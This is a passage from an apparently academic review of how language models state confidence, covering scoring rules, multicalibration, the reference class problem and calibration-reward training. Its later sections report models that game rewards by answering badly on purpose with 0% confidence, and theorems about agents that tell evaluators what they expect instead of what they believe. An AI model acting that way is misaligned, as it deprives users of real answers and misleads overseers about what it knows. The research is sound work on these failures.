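The third condition concerns training as well as what a network could represent. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked the calibration and refinement parts of the loss while training an image classifier. The two parts reached their lowest values at different times, so neither was at its minimum when the total loss was lowest. They recommend stopping when the refinement loss is lowest and correcting the calibration afterwards. Even though a strictly proper score rewards using a signal, training may stop before the network makes full use of it.

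DeGroot and Fienberg treat the fourth condition formally by restricting forecasts to a finite set of values. A forecaster who cannot state the exact success rate does best by choosing the permitted value with the best expected score, and they call such a forecaster "almost well-calibrated". The restriction matters little for ordinary percentages. Rounding to the nearest ten points adds at most 0.0025 to the Brier score, far less than the 0.05625 improvement from recall in the example. But rounding would lose a weaker signal that separated 71% from 74%, because both become 70%.

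### Do activations add anything to the text?

A general objection to the second condition is that a language model computes its activations from the text by fixed arithmetic, so the same text gives the same activations. If X includes the full text, then Z is a function of X, so E[Y | X, Z] = E[Y | X]. Ignoring any signal in the activations therefore loses no score, however useful the signal looks.

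Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). It concerns BERT, an earlier language model, and grammatical properties such as parts of speech. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. If no two sentences produce the same activations, processing doesn't lose any either, because one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT.

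The paper's experiments show how far real predictors are from perfect ones. Pimentel and colleagues compared probes on BERT's activations with probes on a baseline that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, regardless of context. In theory, the activations must contain at least as much information as the baseline. For parts of speech, however, the probes extracted more from BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they extracted about 4% less. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had only finite data to learn from. They also acknowledge that BERT may make information easier to extract, and recommend that researchers define ease of extraction more precisely.

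*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer can use, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log score that any predictor in V can reach when predicting Y from X. The usable information in X is how much lower this score is than the best V can reach without X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the decrypted text for a reader with unlimited computation, but almost none for a reader who cannot break the code.

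Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the definition to information beyond a baseline:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z).

This quantity has the same form as the cost of ignoring Z under the log score, with the predictors limited to V. It can be estimated by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activations, then subtracting one score from the other. Comparing a probe on the activations alone with a probe on the baseline would be misleading, because activations that contained only what the baseline lacked could score worse than the baseline. In ELMo, another early language model, the second layer scored 0.04 bits worse than the first at predicting parts of speech under the plain comparison, and conditioning on the input words halved the gap.

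For stated confidence, the baseline would be the information an outside predictor can extract from the question and answer, and Z would be the model's activations. Ignoring Z can then lower the score even though the activations are a function of the text.

This answers the objection, but the score lost by ignoring internal signals now depends on the chosen family V. The loss may be large with a small classifier that reads the text and disappear with a stronger one. An outsider with the model's files and enough computing power could run the model and read the same activations. If a confidence report scores better than any predictor in V could from the text, something outside V must have produced it. That could be a signal about how the model arrived at this answer or a more powerful assessment of how hard the question is.

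The same limit applies inside the model, because its later layers also have a limited ability to extract information from the earlier ones. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations can contain a lot of information about a property, but little of it is usable when the property is encoded in a highly nonlinear form. A signal might therefore exist in the activations even though the model can't report it.

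Another reason not to measure the lost score against an observer with unlimited knowledge and computation is that such an observer would never need intermediate confidence. A given answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so if X is the full text of the question and answer, E[Y | X] is always 0 or 1, and the best report is always 0% or 100%. This observer needs no internal signals, but only because it has no uncertainty to report. Asking when 80% is a good report therefore already assumes an observer with limited knowledge or computation.

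Because answers are sampled at random, even an observer with unlimited resources cannot tell from the prompt alone which answer a model will give. Suppose a model asked who directed *Fight Club* names David Fincher in seven samples out of ten and someone else in the other three. The best this observer can do is report 70% confidence, for an expected Brier score of 0.21. Activations recorded after the answer depend on the name the model gave, so a report based on them could in principle score zero.

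But this reply works only if X leaves out the answer. When an outside predictor is given both the question and the answer, its input includes the name the model gave, so the activations are again a function of that input. Sampling more answers and counting how many agree does not change this, because the prompt fixes the probabilities of those answers. For reports made after a visible answer, the case for internal signals therefore depends on usable information.

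## How the choice of reference class changes the answer

A policy for reporting confidence can be calibrated on one set of reference classes and badly miscalibrated on another. A reference class is a group of questions whose success rate serves as the probability for each question in it. In the example with two topics and two kinds of recall, reporting 60% for every answer is perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 questions. But for someone who asks only medical questions, the model still reports 60% and is right 40% of the time.

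### Calibration within groups

Reports are calibrated within a group S if, among the questions in S that receive the report R, a share R of the answers is right:

E[Y | R, S] = R.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Multicalibration requires this equation to hold, within a small tolerance, for every group in a chosen collection of possibly overlapping groups. The paper is about fairness. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions would be calibrated within the community but would hurt the members who are likely to repay. The paper's remedy for this kind of group-average report is to check smaller groups as well.

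The table applies three checks to the policies from the example. Each entry is the largest gap, in percentage points, between a report and the success rate of the answers that received it, within any group checked.

| Policy | All questions together | Each topic | Each kind of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 80% or 40%, by topic | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 82.5% or 37.5%, by recall | 0 | 27.5 | 0 |
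| Sincere report, 90% or 50% | 12.5 | 40 | 12.5 |
| The four true success rates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always reporting 60% fails when we check each topic separately. Reporting each topic's average accuracy passes that check but fails when we separate strong from weak recall. With strong recall, answers reported at 80% are right 95% of the time, and answers reported at 40% are right 70% of the time. With weak recall, those figures are 65% and 10%.

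Reporting the four true rates is the only policy that passes both the topic check and the recall check, even if policies may use random numbers. Among the questions that receive a given report v, let the surplus for each combination of topic and recall be the number of right answers minus the number v implies. To pass both checks, the surpluses must sum to zero within each topic and within each kind of recall, so geography with strong recall and medicine with weak recall must have the same surplus. But their success rates are 95% and 10%, so for any v in between, one surplus would be positive and the other negative. Both must therefore be zero, and so must the other two. This means every combination that receives the report v has a success rate of exactly v.

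Checking the average report in each group would not be enough. A model could report 100% for strong recall and 60% for weak recall in geography, and 65% and 15% in medicine. These reports have the right average for each topic and each kind of recall, but all four are off by five percentage points.

### When an internal signal defines the groups

Let Z be an internal signal, such as recall. Calibration within each group of questions that share a value of Z means that E[Y | R, Z] = R. Averaging both sides over the reports in a group gives

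E[R | Z] = E[Y | Z].

The average report in each group must therefore equal the group's success rate, so the reports must vary with the signal wherever the success rate does. The average report must be 82.5% with strong recall and 37.5% with weak recall. The topic averages come to 60% in both groups, 22.5 points off in each. Any policy with the same average report in both groups must be off by at least 22.5 points in one of them.

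A policy's reports can vary with a signal that the policy doesn't use. For example, topic averages would vary with recall strength if recall were strong on most geography questions and weak on most medical ones. A stricter check groups questions by every combination of public features X and signal Z. Only R = E[Y | X, Z] passes this check, and it also has the best attainable Brier score. A policy that uses only the topic gives the same report for geography questions with strong and weak recall, so it cannot match both 95% and 65%.

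Even this check does not require sincerity. The model's credence in the example depends only on recall, so grouping by recall is the same as grouping by credence. To be calibrated within these groups, the model's reports must rise with its credence, averaging 37.5% in the lower group and 82.5% in the higher one. Sincere reports would be 50% and 90%, which fail the check because the model's credences are mistaken.

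Whatever sets the confidence reports must be able to tell the groups apart. An outside predictor that cannot infer from the text whether the model recalled the answer will fail the recall check, however many graded answers it learns from. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) prove a related limit in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*. They show that when a single predictor must perform well on any of several populations, even the optimal one can be better calibrated on some than on others.

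### How an algorithm enforces multicalibration

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts from any set of confidence reports and looks for a group in which the answers given some report have a success rate clearly different from that report. It corrects those reports and searches again. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to language models and describes a version that always makes the correction that lowers the Brier score most. Each correction lowers the score by the share of questions affected times the squared gap between the report and the success rate.

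Here is how that version would work in the example, starting from 60% for every answer. The groups are the two topics and the two kinds of recall, and the calculation ignores the rounding and sampling error that a real application would have.

| Questions corrected | Old report | New report | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 60% | 0.2400 |
| Strong recall | 60% | 82.5% | 0.2147 |
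| Medicine | 60% | 10% | 0.1522 |
| Geography | 82.5% | 95% | 0.1483 |
| Medicine | 82.5% | 70% | 0.1444 |
| Geography | 60% | 65% | 0.1438 |

After the first correction, the medical questions still reported at 60% are exactly those with weak recall. The algorithm can therefore correct a combination of topic and recall that nobody listed as a group. If the list had contained only topics, the algorithm would have stopped at 80% and 40%, with a Brier score of 0.20.

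The process must end because every correction lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of graded answers the process needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but rises steeply as the groups get smaller. They suggest checking every sufficiently large group that a limited kind of computation, such as a small decision tree, can identify. The standard then depends on how powerful a computation one allows, as it does with usable information.

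### What is the probability for one question?

A medical question on which the model's recall is strong belongs to several reference classes, and the model's accuracy differs between them. The model is right on 60% of all questions, 40% of medical questions, 82.5% of questions with strong recall and 70% of questions with both features. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such numbers the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of all the main interpretations of probability face it, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief, though many regard it as a problem for people who define probability as frequency.

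Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable data, which here favours 70%. But the data may not exist. Suppose someone had graded the answers by topic and by recall, but never by both at once. They would have two rates for this question, 40% and 82.5%, and neither class is narrower than the other. If they also knew that the four combinations of topic and recall were equally common, they could work out that the rate for this question's combination lies between 65% and 80%, so both rates are wrong for it. With real questions, one seldom knows how common the combinations are.

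Narrowing the class also has no natural stopping point. The success rate could change if the question is about children's medicine, is written in Portuguese or has several acceptable answers. The narrowest class contains only this answer, and its success rate is 0% or 100%. For this reason, Detommaso and colleagues doubt that it is coherent to speak of the probability that a single answer to a single question is right. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed stopping at a class that cannot be divided further into parts with different rates. But when each answer is already right or wrong, the only classes that meet this condition are those whose answers are all right or all wrong.

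Calling the number a credence does not settle which reference class to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that one still has to say which objective considerations should constrain the credence. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. An answer can then have a 40% probability of being correct given that the question is medical, and 70% given that it is medical and recall is strong, without the two statements conflicting. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which probability should guide a decision. A model that states a single number still has to choose one of them.

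In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that the problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose two predictors often disagree by a wide margin. The questions on which one gives a clearly higher number than the other form a new reference class. The predictors' average reports on this class differ, so at least one of them must miss the class's success rate by at least half the difference. Correcting that predictor lowers its Brier score, and repeating this soon leaves few large disagreements. Roth and Tolbert estimate that around 34,000 data points would bring two fairly accurate predictors to within five points of each other on 95% of cases.

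The procedure finds errors only where the predictors disagree, so they can agree and still be inaccurate. In the example, the topic policy and the recall policy differ by 42.5 points on medical questions with strong recall (40% against 82.5%, where the true rate is 70%) and on geography questions with weak recall (80% against 37.5%, where it is 65%). Correcting both policies on both groups brings them within 2.5 points of each other on every question. But on medical questions with weak recall, they still report 40% and 37.5%, while the model is right 10% of the time.

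### Estimating what one number hides

The grouping loss, which appeared in the split of the Brier score as the information lost, measures how much true success rates vary among cases that receive the same report. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk score of 60%. The people who receive that score might include a subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. Each subgroup's cancer rate differs from the score by 40 percentage points, so if the two are equally large, the grouping loss at that score is 0.4² = 0.16.

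Nobody can observe the true probability for each person, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the loss. They take the cases with similar scores, divide them into regions and measure how much the success rate varies between regions. This misses variation within regions, so the true loss can be larger. To keep the estimate from being too high, they correct for chance differences between small regions and for variation that the reports had already captured, which appears when a bin mixes different reports, such as 72% and 78%.

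The estimate of grouping loss depends on how the questions are divided into regions. For the topic averages, dividing the questions by recall recovers the full grouping loss of 0.05625, while dividing them by their first letter would probably give an estimate near zero. An estimate near zero therefore doesn't show that the grouping loss itself is near zero.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked the open models LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral for people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. In one test, they asked Mistral-7B repeatedly for the birth years of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. Over all 5,000 people, its confidence was close to its accuracy. When they split the people by nationality, calibration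 was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

They also used a decision tree to group questions by the model's last-layer activations, then recalibrated each group separately. The largest improvement was for Mistral-7B's stated confidence about composers. Ordinary recalibration improved the Brier score (in a version that runs from 0 to 2) from 1.28 to 0.34 but barely changed the estimated grouping loss, from 0.096 to 0.091. Recalibrating eight groups separately reduced the grouping loss to 0.009 and the Brier score to 0.27. Birth years had little grouping loss to remove, and the score improved only from 0.111 to 0.110. The method had no advantage on open-ended questions.

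The tree used internal activations, but these results do not show that an internal signal was necessary, because a program that used only the question might have found the same groups.

### Multicalibrated confidence in language models

Checking groups separately matters for language models because their reliability varies widely between tasks. Detommaso and colleagues contrast questions about US state capitals with requests for citations for functional analysis theorems.

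The starting score was the probability that a model gave to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether an answer was correct. The groups came from clustering similar questions, or from a model's yes-or-no answers about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average Brier score over four models was 0.305 before any correction and 0.230 after ordinary recalibration. The standard multicalibration algorithm did worse than ordinary recalibration, at 0.252, because it fitted chance patterns in small groups. A modified version, which corrected larger groups and stopped early, reached 0.225, so most of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration.

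Grouping answers by how the model reasoned has since brought larger improvements. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used a language model to annotate chains of thought from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for features such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or considered several plausible answers.

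Fedorova and colleagues found a case much like the invented example in which the topic averages failed. Among MMLU answers about computer security that had a confidence between 70% and 80% after calibration by topic, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy 74.7%, so the reports looked well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest. This comparison rests on fewer than 100 answers, but adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on all four of the paper's question sets, by 4.5% to 15.0%. On MMLU, it fell from 0.127 to 0.112.

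These groups fall between public features and internal signals, because anyone who can read the chain of thought can identify them, but the question and final answer alone are not enough. The confidence came from a separate program that corrected scores afterward, so the results do not show that Qwen3-8B used its uncertainty when stating a number.

Calibration can also depend on how many correct answers a question has. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. When questions had more correct answers, models were right more often but less confident. Methods that were well calibrated on single-answer questions became badly miscalibrated on a mix of all four types. One likely reason is that methods based on agreement between a model's answers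 give low confidence when the model alternates between several correct ones.

### Are classes based on the model's own state special?

One could argue that the model's internal state gives the right reference class for its own reports, because people should use all their evidence when they say how sure they are. A doctor who clearly remembers a dose has a better basis for confidence than the profession's average accuracy on doses. Likewise, a model's activations may contain information about how well it recalled a particular fact, while the topic identifies only the kind of question.

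The argument for using all the evidence supports the reference class that combines topic and recall, because the topic is also evidence. It doesn't give recall, the internal part, priority over topic. When recall is strong on a medical question, using recall alone gives a confidence of 82.5%, but the model is right on 70% of such questions.

The model's internal state also does not determine a single reference class, because someone must still choose what to measure and how finely to divide it. One could group questions by the agreement among repeated answers, by the probability of the word "True", or by a probe on any layer, and each would group them differently. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, found that intermediate layers gave a better confidence signal than the last one. A class defined by the complete set of activations may contain only one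 answer, in which case its success rate is again 0% or 100%.

The choice of reference class also depends on the purpose of the report. Fedorova and colleagues call topics such as medicine "externally important" because users need reliable reports there whether or not the topic helps to predict errors. They value reasoning groups only because they make predictions more accurate. A patient can check whether reports about medicine are reliable but cannot tell which answers came from weak recall. The patient would still benefit from a policy that used recall, because it would report 70% for some answers and 10% for others instead of 40% for all of them.

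Internal classes may have a practical advantage if their success rates are similar across topics. Fedorova and colleagues found some evidence for this. Calibrating on reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics compared with ordinary recalibration. It gave a better Brier score than calibrating on topics for three of the four question sets, but a worse one for PopQA, a set of factual questions (0.125 against 0.114). Whether internal or public classes are more useful therefore depends on the questions, but using both gave the lowest Brier score on all four sets.

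## Whether training on outcomes rewards the credence or the success rate

A strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards honesty in an agent that chooses its report to get a good score. Training a language model is different, because an algorithm changes the model according to the scores its reports receive. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed these rules to assess forecasts, in fields such as meteorology and economics, and as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The second use comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1971 about eliciting personal probabilities.

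### Eliciting a credence and selecting a policy

Savage's agent decides what to report by its own lights. If its credence that an answer is right is c and it reports r, the Brier score it expects is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c).

This is lowest at r = c, so an agent that wants a low score reports its credence, however inaccurate that credence is.

Training scores a model's reports against actual outcomes instead of the model's expectations. As shown earlier, if a model is right at a rate q on a group of questions, the single report that scores best on average across them is q, whatever the model's credence.

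To see when the two agree, let C be the model's credence and let I be all the information its reports can depend on, including C. Let Q = E[Y | I] be the success rate given that information. The report with the best score is Q, and the sincere report C scores worse by

E[(C − Q)²].

This is zero only if C = Q on essentially every question. Elicitation and selection therefore favour the same reports only when the credence equals the success rate given the available information. Calibrated credences are enough if the reports can depend only on the credence. But if the model in the example with two topics and two kinds of recall had calibrated credences of 82.5% and 37.5%, training could still improve its score by making its reports depend on the topic too.

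The table shows how much the two can differ when the credences are 0.9 and 0.5, as in the original example. The middle column uses those credences as the probabilities of being right.

| Policy | Brier score the model expects | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere report, 90% or 50% | 0.170 | 0.200 |
| 82.5% or 37.5%, by recall | 0.181 | 0.189 |
| The four true success rates | 0.226 | 0.144 |
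| 80% or 40%, by topic | 0.260 | 0.200 |

Reporting its credences sincerely gives the model the best expected score, if the expectation is calculated from those credences. But sincere reports are overconfident when compared with actual outcomes, and they score no better than the topic averages.

The model gets the medical questions with strong recall right 70% of the time. Reporting 90% on them gives an average score of 0.25, and reporting 70% gives 0.21, so training pushes the report down towards 70%. The model's credence could fall to 0.7, which would make the new report sincere, or it could stay at 0.9 while the model learned to write "70%" on such questions. Both changes produce the same reports and therefore the same score, so training on the score doesn't favor either.

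Friedl and colleagues point to another difference. Elicitation methods take an agent's goals as given and offer a real payoff that makes revealing private information serve those goals. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only because the winner actually receives it. A deployed chatbot gets no payoff for the confidence it states, so its developers need training to make it report honestly even when nobody is scoring its reports.

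### A reward for the answer and the confidence together

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several responses to each question, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward for factual or mathematical questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence r as well and subtracted the Brier penalty:

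reward = y − (r − y)².

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives an answer with 90% stated confidence a reward of 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01.

It may seem that the model could gain by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that it cannot. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward works out to

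p² − (r − p)².

For any answer, the average reward is highest when the confidence r equals p, and it is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. The average reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

In this proof, p is the true probability of being right, so the theorem is about what the reward selects for. Damani and colleagues have in mind a predictor with limited information or computation, so the reward favours the success rate given the information and computation available to the model.

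They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the information it needed. The table gives results on HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
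|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The model trained only for correctness stated a confidence above 90% on almost every question. RLCR made the stated confidences much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. However, stating 62% for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 did not require giving different questions different confidences. The stated confidences did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69.

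On six other sets of questions, the average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness only and 0.21 after RLCR. A model can also seem well calibrated by coincidence. The model trained only for correctness stated confidence between 85% and 100% everywhere, and it seemed well calibrated on one of these sets, CommonsenseQA, because it happened to get about 90% of the answers right.

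Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to a question add up to at most 100%, as probabilities should. After RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other question sets. Success rates must obey the same rule as coherent credences, so this check cannot show which of the two the model has learned to report.

The same reward can be derived from how people use confidence reports. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers users who each accept an answer only if its stated confidence r reaches some threshold t. An accepted answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a rejected answer earns 2t − 1. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is 2ry − r², which equals the RLCR reward when y is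 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wu and colleagues also replaced stated confidence with the output of the "critic", a network that some training algorithms use to predict the reward, and found it a strong baseline. Training on outcomes can therefore produce useful confidence estimates in a network that only predicts success.

Other methods reward the success rate without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the probability that a model gives to each confidence from 0 to 100 and computes the average squared error over all of them. This loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the success rate, such as 67 for a rate of 66.7%. The paper describes the loss as encouraging a model to report "its true probability of being correct", which its theorem defines as the probability of a right answer given the question,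 though the phrase alone could also mean the model's credence. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, the method lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04, but on StrategyQA, which the model had not been trained on, only from 0.147 to 0.139.

Li and colleagues also criticise earlier work, including that of Lin, Hilton and Evans, for using a model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions as the training target. Such a target is a group-average report, which assigns every question in the group the same probability of being answered correctly. A proper score computed on individual answers doesn't impose this grouping, but whether it leads a model to use internal signals depends on the conditions set out earlier.

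### Which rewards a model can game

RLCR works only because the reward for correctness is large enough to outweigh what a model could gain by failing on purpose. When Damani and colleagues took a model that was right 63% of the time and trained it further on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score and ECE. These reports may have been sincere, if the model had any credence about whether an empty answer would be marked wrong. When they applied the penalty only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, the model kept an accuracy of 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08.

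Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(r) be the reward for a right answer with confidence r, and g(r) the reward for a wrong one. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p f(r) + (1 − p) g(r). They show that three conditions are necessary and sufficient for a reward that never makes it pay to misreport the success rate or to answer badly on purpose:

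1. For every r between 0 and 1, f′(r)/(r − 1) = g′(r)/r. This makes the slope of the expected reward zero when the report equals the probability of being right.
2. That common value is never positive. Higher confidence then never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one, and the report r = p is a maximum.
3. As r approaches zero, f(r) is at least as large as g(r).

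The third condition rules out deliberate failure. If the model accurately reports its chance of success, p, its expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). If this difference is never negative, the model never gains by lowering its chance of success. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, it is enough to check the difference when confidence is near zero.

If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, the reward is 1 − 2(1 − r)² for a right answer and −2r² for a wrong one. Near zero confidence, the reward is close to −1 for a right answer and close to 0 for a wrong one, so the third condition fails. The average reward for an accurate report is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model therefore does better to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence on any question it would get right less than half the time. Subtracting the log score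 instead of the Brier score raises this threshold to about 65%.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and measured the model's accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
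| Correctness minus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the last two rewards, the relative drop in accuracy was largest on the hard questions, as one would expect if the model was failing selectively. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The incentive does not always take effect. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, doubling the penalty barely changed accuracy, even on problems the model solved only about a third of the time. On another mathematics set, DeepMath-103K, the same reward reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues found a similar contrast with the log score. The model almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence in an artificial task that required guessing the next of several random draws, but its accuracy on HotpotQA was still 59.5%.

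Even among rewards that are all highest when the model reports its true success rate, the choice of reward affects what it reports. Tan and colleagues compared several that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, and models trained with a milder penalty for overconfidence generally ended up more overconfident. The proofs describe the best possible policy, so a model that doesn't reach it in training may report neither its success rate nor its credence.

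### Training on the model's own variability

Developers can also train a model to express confidence that matches an estimate of its own uncertainty, without telling it which answers are right. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their version Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers from the model to each of several thousand trivia questions and measured its confidence in each answer by the share of the others that did not contradict it. They then added a matching phrase to each answer, such as "possible" for 40 to 55% or "very likely" for 80 to 90%, and trained the model to imitate the edited answers.

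Eikema and colleagues tested the method with a faithfulness score like that of Liu and colleagues. A score of 1 means that the wording perfectly matches the consistency of the answers, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

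The training target in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is much closer to the credence standard, if agreement among answers measures credence. Suppose that in the two-topic example, the model's answers agreed 90% of the time when recall was strong and 50% when it was weak. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would teach it to say "very likely" in the first case and "possible" in the second. The model would then call an answer to a medical question with weak recall "possible", although 90% of such answers are wrong. Training on outcomes would push its stated confidence in those answers towards 10%. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would also teach a model that always gave the same wrong answer to call that answer certain.

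The method can also produce odd sentences. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley and named no one else. The reply is faithful to the variation in the model's answers, but not very helpful.

A model's reports can match the target without depending on its uncertainty about the particular question. For example, it could learn from its training examples that answers about obscure films usually vary, and say "possible" about all of them. Leaving out correctness labels changes the quantity that the reports should match, but a model can still estimate that quantity from public features.

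### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues study how to train a system to report what it believes, even about things its developers cannot check. This problem is known as eliciting latent knowledge. They mostly consider best guesses, such as "The sun is shining", rather than probabilities, so an honest answer is the one the system considers most probable.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. If the linesmen are 99% accurate, a referee who believes them will occasionally give an honest answer that is false, because the available information was misleading. Another referee has perfect linesmen but thinks they have taken bribes, so overrules them. This referee is also honest, but wrong because of a mistaken view of the world.

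The paper's first theorem is that honest and truthful answers coincide when the agent's observations settle the answer and the agent is capable enough. Capability here means acting almost optimally under every possible change to the environment, which is a very demanding standard. The proof uses an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, such an agent must have an almost accurate model of the world. Its credences are therefore close to the true probabilities given what it observes. If the observations settle the answer, the true probability of the correct value is 1. An agent whose credence in that value is off by less than one half therefore gives it more than 50%, and its best guess is correct.

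Part of this proof carries over to probabilities. A capable enough agent's credences are close to the true probabilities even when its observations don't settle the answer. Its credence in an answer is therefore close to the success rate given its information, so elicitation and selection favour nearly the same report. But a credence only gets closer to the true probability as the agent becomes more capable, whereas a best guess becomes exactly right once the agent passes the threshold.

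Best guesses also hide differences that matter for stated confidence. Suppose the model in the example had to say only whether its answer was right. With strong recall its credence is 0.9, so its honest reply would be "right" in both topics. This is also the most accurate reply, because the success rates are 95% and 70%. With weak recall its credence is 0.5, so "right" and "wrong" are equally honest. The most accurate replies would then be "right" in geography, where the success rate is 65%, and "wrong" in medicine, where it is 10%. Training on outcomes would therefore favour entirely honest best guesses, but the percentages it favoured would be the four success rates, which all differ from the model's credences.

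### When training does not settle which policy results

Developers usually cannot observe the truth directly, so they reward answers that an evaluator accepts. The evaluator may be a person, another model or a program that compares the answer with a reference. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this situation.

The first assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Any fully capable agent will then give the answer the evaluator expects, even when it believes something else. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

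The second, their impossibility theorem, applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It has two main premises:

- There is some situation outside training in which the evaluator would be wrong.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that are equally capable in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

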